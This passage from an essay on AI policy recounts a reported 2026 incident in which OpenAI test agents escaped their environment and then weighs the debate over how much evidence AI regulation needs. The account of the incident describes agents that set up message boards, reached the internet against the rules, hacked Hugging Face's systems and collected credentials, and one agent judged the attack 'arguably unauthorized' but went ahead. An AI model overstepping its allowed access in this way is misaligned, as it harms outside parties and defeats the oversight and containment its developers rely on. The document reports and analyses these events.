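OpenAI had assumed its test environment would prevent an escape, and still described it as "highly isolated" in its first account of the escape. It had also received internal warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Staff traced the alert to the message board but decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

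In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected software, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new message board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

The monitoring tool worked, but the people who received its alerts carried on. An alert averts no loss in that case, so r in the rule was close to zero. Pausing one evaluation for a few days would also have used few resources compared with the later investigation. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

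Outsiders can't fully check the signals from May and June, because the public account of them comes mainly from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days of work at OpenAI's premises for METR and Redwood Research. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

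#### Which prediction came true

Newport argued in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that the systems got past restrictions and hacked into servers because their designers had built them to do that, and he blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness". Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* agreed that the attack was unsurprising but still called it a case of a misaligned AI going rogue, since following an instruction by unacceptable means is one form of misalignment.

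Newport is right about the poor containment, but he understates what the agents did. OpenAI published reasoning in which one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and added "Yet goal solution". The agents had some grasp of the boundary but attacked anyway. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means that the models went well past OpenAI's intentions, but not if it means that they had formed malicious aims.

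The July attack supports earlier warnings that agents could escape a test and harm another company. It does not confirm predictions that models will seek power for its own sake, although some agents, instead of working on their own tasks, began collecting access and credentials that might help the group.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would "soon" have similar abilities, but gave no date. By the time OpenAI wrote this, in late August, Anthropic and Meta had said that their own models had also hacked real systems in pre-release testing. Such events were evidently less rare than they had seemed from the public record in June.

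### Waiting for evidence or producing it

Governments face the same choice as safety organisations, but the consequences of choosing wrongly are larger either way. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma".

Waiting is worthwhile only if better evidence is coming. Suppose the 2% risk in the earlier example is spread evenly over a year and k is 5. Warning now has an expected net value of about 1.1. If a perfect test is two months away, waiting for it is worth about 8.3, because the organisation can then warn only if the danger is real. If no such test is coming, waiting only uses up time in which a warning could have helped. Much of the dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy is about which of these situations governments are in.

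Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. They wrote during the debate over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard delays action and can keep the missing evidence from appearing.

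Newsom wrote in his veto that the state's approach had to be "based on empirical evidence and science". If that means only harm that has already happened, no warning about a new danger can qualify. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the working group he set up afterwards, also accepts prediction, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence. By that standard, officials had some evidence about AI agents that hack before July 2026, though it did not yet include an attack on another company.

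**Whether acting early can do harm.** Bommasani and colleagues warned that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. Casper and colleagues partly agree. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a model, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce knowledge.

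Bommasani and colleagues recommended studying marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. This keeps governments from blaming AI for dangers that would exist anyway. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, went further in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote. He wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risks. That could delay new rules indefinitely, because researchers may never agree that they understand a technology that changes every few months.

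Casper and colleagues' best argument is that the evidence may not arrive by itself. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a court might later see the record. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a long period without accidents can be misleading, as it was before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

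The Hugging Face attack supports this argument. California's law did not require OpenAI to report it, and the public learned of it because the victim noticed and spoke up. The later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta were voluntary too. Anyone counting public incidents in June would have underestimated the risk, and waiting would not have corrected the count unless companies chose to disclose incidents.

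Other parts of Casper and colleagues' case are weaker. They compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, but they chose industries whose products turned out to be dangerous. A fair comparison would also include warnings that proved wrong. They also note that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement had business affiliations that it did not list. Readers should know about such affiliations, but the affiliations don't make the statement's argument wrong.

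### What each side would accept on weak evidence

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest.

| Action | Bommasani and colleagues (2024) | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for more research on risks | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor and report harmful incidents | Yes, as part of an early-warning system | Yes, as a legal duty |
| Make developers disclose safety information | Favour transparency, but want study of what to share and with whom | Yes, with a redacted version for the public |
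| Register the most capable models | It "might improve transparency" | Yes, as a legal duty |
| Use computing power to decide which models a rule covers | Want firmer evidence for the numbers | Yes, for process rules |
| Restrict what developers may do with a model | Only on strong evidence, if the policy is highly committal | Weak evidence can justify waiting |

The warning rule helps explain the pattern, because the same weak evidence can justify a reporting duty but not a ban on releasing the model. Suppose again that the chance of harm is 2% and the loss is 1,000, and ignore credibility. A reporting duty that averts only 5% of the loss has an expected benefit of 1, so it is worthwhile at a cost of 0.5. A ban might avert 90% of the loss, for an expected benefit of 18, but at a cost of 40 it would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were above about 4.4%.

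Casper and colleagues call the harm from a badly chosen threshold "practically negligible", because some companies would merely do extra paperwork. This assumes that process rules are easy to comply with, which is convincing for registration but less so for an independent risk assessment. Such an assessment is also on their list of 15 measures, and it takes skilled staff and access to confidential systems. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this, but a smaller company may not have the staff.

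Bommasani and a larger group moved closer to the position of Casper and colleagues in a July 2025 article in *Science*, to which Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* directs readers. The group recommended that governments require major companies to disclose more about their safety practices, encourage testing before release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They noted that the tobacco industry had used uncertainty to hold back regulation. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how far to make such measures compulsory and how much evidence a restriction needs.

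Both versions of the Bommasani proposal include a way to act without first agreeing on p. Governments would decide in advance how to respond if a model shows a certain capability or causes a certain harm. People can accept the same plan whether they expect that evidence next year or never. The plan would also make false alarms easier to judge, because anyone issuing a warning would have to name the agreed condition that a model had met. However, the condition has to be measurable. OpenAI's dispute with The Midas Project over "long-range autonomy" began because the two sides read the wording of such a rule differently.
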